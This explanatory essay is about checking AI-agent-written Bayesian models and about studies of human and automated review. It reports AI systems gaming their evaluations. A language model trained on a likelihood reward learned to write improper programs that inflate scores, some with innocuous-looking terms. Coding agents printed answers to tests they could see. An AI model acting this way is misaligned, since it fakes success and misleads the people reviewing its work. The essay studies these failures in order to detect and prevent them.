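When Dürr presented AutoStan on the Stan forum, Aki Vehtari, a statistician and Stan developer, replied that fully automatic modelling has problems with overfitting and losing explainability "when the components are not well informed". He added that both problems had been obvious years earlier in the Automatic Statistician.

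Vehtari didn't elaborate, but the Automatic Statistician's model of airline passengers illustrates what he may have meant. It adds a straight-line trend to a smooth curve, and a slow rise in the data could belong to either. If each component's value in some month had a posterior standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them were −0.98, their sum would have a standard deviation of only 2. The data would determine the total well but not how to divide it, so the component that the report calls "a linearly increasing function" might be much steeper or almost flat. The formula is readable, but its parts don't have the definite meanings that a reader would give them.

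Vehtari thought agents could usefully speed up exploring models, but that people would still need to understand the results because agents "do make silly things, too". He would also want to see the scores of intermediate models, give the agent more context and choose some components for it to test. Dürr answered that AutoStan logs the intermediate scores. He thought held-out data might control some of the overfitting. He conceded that explainability was harder, but said that with Stan a person can at least understand what the agent is doing.

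Understanding the code doesn't always show whether an improvement is real. A reviewer can see the false bend that AutoStan added at x = 0, but the code would look the same if the bend were real. The columns had no meaningful names, so knowledge of the subject couldn't help either. The reviewer would need new data. The bend improved NLPD by 0.010. If the difference in log density between the models with and without the bend has a standard deviation of 0.1 across observations, the reviewer would need about 400 new observations for a gain of that size to be twice its standard error.

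### A variance in place of a standard deviation

Some errors are in the code itself, but only a careful reader would see them. Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic (2025), in *RefineStat*, give an example from PyMC, where a language model writes

`pm.Normal(..., sigma=sigma**2)`

when it should have written `sigma=sigma`. PyMC expects a standard deviation here, and the program gives it a variance. The code can still run, but it specifies a different model.

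The consequences depend on the rest of the program. If it estimates a constant sigma with a vague prior, the sampler can compensate. For noise with a true standard deviation of 0.3, the posterior for sigma will settle near 0.55, because 0.55² is about 0.3. The predictions hardly change, so the mistake doesn't show up in the NLPD, but anyone who takes sigma to be the standard deviation overestimates it by about 83%.

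The sampler can't compensate if the program fixes the value. The same slip would turn AutoStan's fixed outlier standard deviation of 10 into 100. With 6% outliers and an ordinary standard deviation of 0.5, the probability that a residual of 2.0 is an outlier would fall from 90% to 49%.

RefineStat, a system by Kanda and colleagues, automates some of the checking. Small language models write PyMC programs, and RefineStat tests each statement as they write it. The distribution must exist in PyMC, its parameters must have the right names, and their values must have a permitted type and range. The language model rewrites any statement that fails. After fitting, the system calculates seven diagnostics, including R-hat and the number of divergences, and normally accepts a program that passes at least five.

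According to Kanda and colleagues, confusing the variance with the standard deviation often inflates the uncertainty and can make sampling fail, which the diagnostics would detect. But when the sampler can compensate, `sigma**2` would probably pass every test, because it is a positive number where one is expected and the chains may converge normally. A reader could catch the error by checking units. If the response is in metres, `sigma**2` is in square metres and can't be a standard deviation.

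AutoStan's programs need another check of this kind because each Stan file contains the likelihood twice, once to fit the parameters and once to calculate the log density of each test response for the score. The agent writes both versions, and they could differ. The program also receives the test responses, which it needs for the score, so a reader should confirm that the fitting part never uses them. A program that did use them could get an excellent score without being a better model. Dürr reports no case of either problem.

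### Scores that are not probabilities

NLPD is a fair score only if the reported densities integrate to one over all possible responses. Suppose a programmer forgot the weights in a contamination mixture and added the two normal densities, so the result integrated to two. With the other parameters unchanged and an outlier share of 6%, this mistake would raise the reported density at every test point by at least 6%. NLPD would fall by at least 0.06, more than twice AutoStan's lead over TabPFN, though the model would be no better.

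Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, found that language models can learn to produce such programs when their training rewards high likelihoods. Let Z(y) be the likelihood that a program reports for a dataset y, averaged over its prior. A proper model satisfies

∫ Z(y) dy = 1

and a program that violates this is what they call likelihood hacking. For discrete data, the integral is a sum.

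Researchers trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to write PyMC programs, using log Z(y) as the reward. Each dataset consisted of three yes-or-no outcomes, so there were only eight possible datasets, and the researchers could check a program by adding up its eight values of Z(y), which should sum to one. No probability exceeds one, so a proper program can't earn a reward above zero. In both training runs, improper programs had appeared by the fifth step. Only 106 of about 34,600 valid programs had rewards above zero, but in one of the periodic checks, which covered five to ten programs each, 20% were improper. Some of the terms that made programs improper had names that suggested routine modelling practice, so a hurried reader might have accepted them.

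AutoStan has the same weakness in principle. Its agent was not trained on NLPD, but it searches for programs that lower NLPD, and the scoring script accepts whatever densities those programs output.

Karwowski and colleagues address the problem by restricting the language. A program must use each observation exactly once, may not add arbitrary terms to its score, and may not add densities together without weights. They prove that in an idealised language with these rules, every program's likelihood integrates to one. Their prototype, SafeStan, checks whether Stan code follows the rules before anyone runs it.

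The restriction rules out some legitimate models. Of 1,163 Stan models collected from public sources, 721 (62%) met the rules unchanged or with mechanical edits. Hand-coded mixtures were among the most common obstacles. AutoStan's best model would probably fail too, because Stan users have to code its contamination mixture by hand. Karwowski and colleagues estimate that requiring proper priors and adding a built-in mixture would raise the share to about 80%. The checks can also raise false alarms. In one training run, they penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them because a comment mentioned a banned feature.

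With a single response variable, the scoring script can also check numerically whether the predictive density integrates to one. AutoStan's script supplies the test responses to the program, so it could instead supply 1,000 evenly spaced values of y at one x, from far below the data to far above. The sum of the reported densities, multiplied by the spacing, should be close to one. Neither this test nor SafeStan would catch the variance mistake, because a normal distribution with the wrong standard deviation still integrates to one.

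### What people do with a transparent model

The best evidence on whether transparency helps people find mistakes comes from experiments with a linear regression, a much simpler model than a Stan program. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four randomised experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the model's help. The model used either two features of the apartment or eight, and some participants saw its coefficients while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the models and apartments so that, with one exception, everyone saw the same predictions.

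In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed its predictions best. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, even though the model was more accurate than the participants.

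The last two apartments were unusual, each with one bedroom but two or three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prices were far too high. Participants who could see this coefficient still corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment less than those who couldn't (p = 0.003). For the two-bathroom apartment, the size of the correction didn't differ significantly, but participants who saw the coefficients made worse estimates of the actual sale price.

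The later experiments tested possible explanations:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Correcting the model's large mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original version | Worse when people saw the coefficients |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Again worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | People who saw the coefficients did better than in experiments 1 and 2 |
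| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments | Worse without the note; almost no difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people overlooked the odd combination of rooms because the coefficients overloaded them with information. Experiment 4 supports this explanation. So does a later analysis of the first two experiments, in which people who saw all eight coefficients made the least accurate estimates for ordinary apartments.

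The participants weren't statisticians, and their task was to correct a price rather than a formula. A statistician might do better, but a Stan program has much more to take in than two coefficients. The last two experiments suggest two ways to help reviewers. They could write down what they expect, such as a plausible range for the noise, before opening the model. The agent's report could also point out the observations the model fits worst. These experiments didn't test either idea on statistical code.

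### How analysts check an agent's work

Studies of professionals have looked more at how they check AI-generated analyses than at how many errors they catch. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu and colleagues (2023) observed 22 analysts doing such checks with access to the code, plain-language explanations, and tables and plots of the data. Some mainly followed the procedure, while others mainly examined the data. The researchers distinguished noticing a possible problem from confirming that it was an error. They had warned the analysts to expect mistakes, so analysts may be less vigilant in everyday work.

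Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) note in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* that analysts in Gu and colleagues' study who were comfortable with code read it directly, while others preferred the plain-language explanations or went back to the original data. Readable code therefore helps some reviewers much more than others.

Hugie and colleagues observed ten biologists using Claude Science, Anthropic's AI system for scientific analysis, on their own tissue images. Eight struggled to follow what the agent was doing while it worked. All ten checked its results by looking at images, often drawing on their knowledge of the tissue. The agent produced 75 visualisations, none of them interactive. Four biologists opened their data in a separate image viewer, and one of them got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

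These biologists mainly checked a result by comparing it with the material it came from. The equivalent check for a Stan model is to plot its predictions against the data, which is also possible with a black box. The study doesn't show how many errors the biologists missed, because they were analysing new data for which the correct answers weren't known.

Explanations can make checking worse. Hugie and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, whether or not they were correct. In another experiment, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, explanations reduced overreliance when checking was worth the effort.

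None of these studies gave statisticians AI-written Bayesian models with known errors and counted how many of the errors they found. Doing so would test Dürr's claim directly. Researchers could plant mistakes such as `sigma**2` in working programs and give half the reviewers only the predictions.

### Language models as readers

The reader may also be another AI system. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, measure whether a language model can work out how a fitted model behaves from its printed description alone. They generate data from a known function, fit a model and give GPT-4o the printed result with a question. For example, the description might contain the equation

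y = 2.98 x₀ + 1.97 x₁ + 0.03 x₂ + 0.01

and the question might ask for the prediction when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are zero. The answer is 5.97. There are 200 tests, which also cover matters such as which inputs are important, how a change in one input affects the prediction, and what input would produce a given output.

GPT-4o answered 69% of the questions correctly for ordinary linear regression and 17% for TabPFN-2.5. Singh and colleagues then had coding agents invent new kinds of regression model that would score well on both accuracy and readability. For one of these, HingeEBM, GPT-4o answered 71% correctly. HingeEBM also predicted nearly as well as TabPFN on 65 datasets, although the comparison used only the error of the point predictions. The questions did not test whether a reader can understand a variance function or an outlier share.

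The search showed that a printed model can mislead. The coding agents could see 43 of the 200 tests, and some of their models printed the answers to those tests. These models scored lower on the 157 hidden tests.

The other problem is that the printed equation can be simpler than the model that makes the predictions. HingeEBM can bend its response to an input but print a single slope for it. Suppose a model predicts 0 for negative x and 2x for positive x. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the closest straight line is x + 0.5. A reader using that line would calculate −0.5 at x = −1, where the model predicts 0, and couldn't tell from the line that the model bends. Stan runs the same code that people read, so this mismatch can't arise unless someone reads a summary instead.

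The new models did help other AI agents analyse data. On 13 datasets with expert reference analyses, access to the models raised the average ratings GPT-4o gave four agents by 8% to 73%. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their measure reflects readability for humans. The measure also mostly tests whether a reader can work out what a model does, and in the apartment experiments, the people who were best at that were no better at correcting the model's large mistakes.

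### Long programs and short descriptions

Longer programs are harder to read. The first ring-and-clusters program from Tedesco and Finazzi's agent is close to the size limit and contains 53 constants. A reader who checked each constant correctly 99% of the time would have a 41% chance of making at least one mistake in that program, compared with 12% in a program with 13 constants, like the shortest one for the dividing curve.

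The formulas are also hard to recognise. The agent's library has no ring-shaped distribution, so the program builds a ring from mixtures of normal distributions. It uses a mixture of five for the first response and a mixture of two for the second, with centres that depend on the first response. A comment at the top of the program helps by describing the ring and the two clusters in plain words.

Such a comment is a separate claim that someone has to check against the code. This one describes the ring as "isotropic", meaning the same in every direction, but the program's formulas treat the two responses differently. In an isotropic ring, both responses have the same variance. With a radius of 2, the formulas give variances of about 2.19 and 2.15, so the comment is nearly right on this test.

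A comment can accurately describe a model that is wrong. The program makes the two clusters almost round, with standard deviations of 0.22 and 0.23. The true clusters are elongated, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in one direction and between 0.10 and 0.13 in the other. Someone who reads the code carefully can see that the program assumes round clusters, but has to look at the data to find out that the true clusters aren't round. Tedesco and Finazzi therefore recommend checking the model's validity independently as well as inspecting the program.

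Users who can't read Stan depend on the agent's description of its model and are the least able to check it. They could ask a second agent to describe the same code without seeing the first description, and consult a statistician if the descriptions disagree. Both agents could make the same mistake, though, so agreement wouldn't prove that either description is right.

### Records of the search

Some errors don't appear in the finished program. The final AutoStan program doesn't show how many test scores the agent saw before choosing it, but the log does. The log contains measured scores, but its explanations for each change are the agent's own account.

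*Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (Sun, Gordon and Ge, 2026) presents a group of agents that build and test Bayesian models. A central feature of the system is that the agents document all their modelling decisions.

An experiment with automated auditors suggests that these records are useful. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, gave a language model research projects produced by two AI systems and asked whether each had a particular fault. For each type of fault, they used 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor received either the finished paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs:

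| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with the paper, code and logs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Results selected by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as guessing. The code and logs helped with every fault, but the auditor always received them together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults, and these may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise naturally.

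The auditor still made many mistakes. With full records, it found 78% of the faults but also raised an alarm for 30% of the sound projects. If only one project in ten had a fault, about 22% of its alarms would be correct, and a person would have to investigate the others to learn that they were false.
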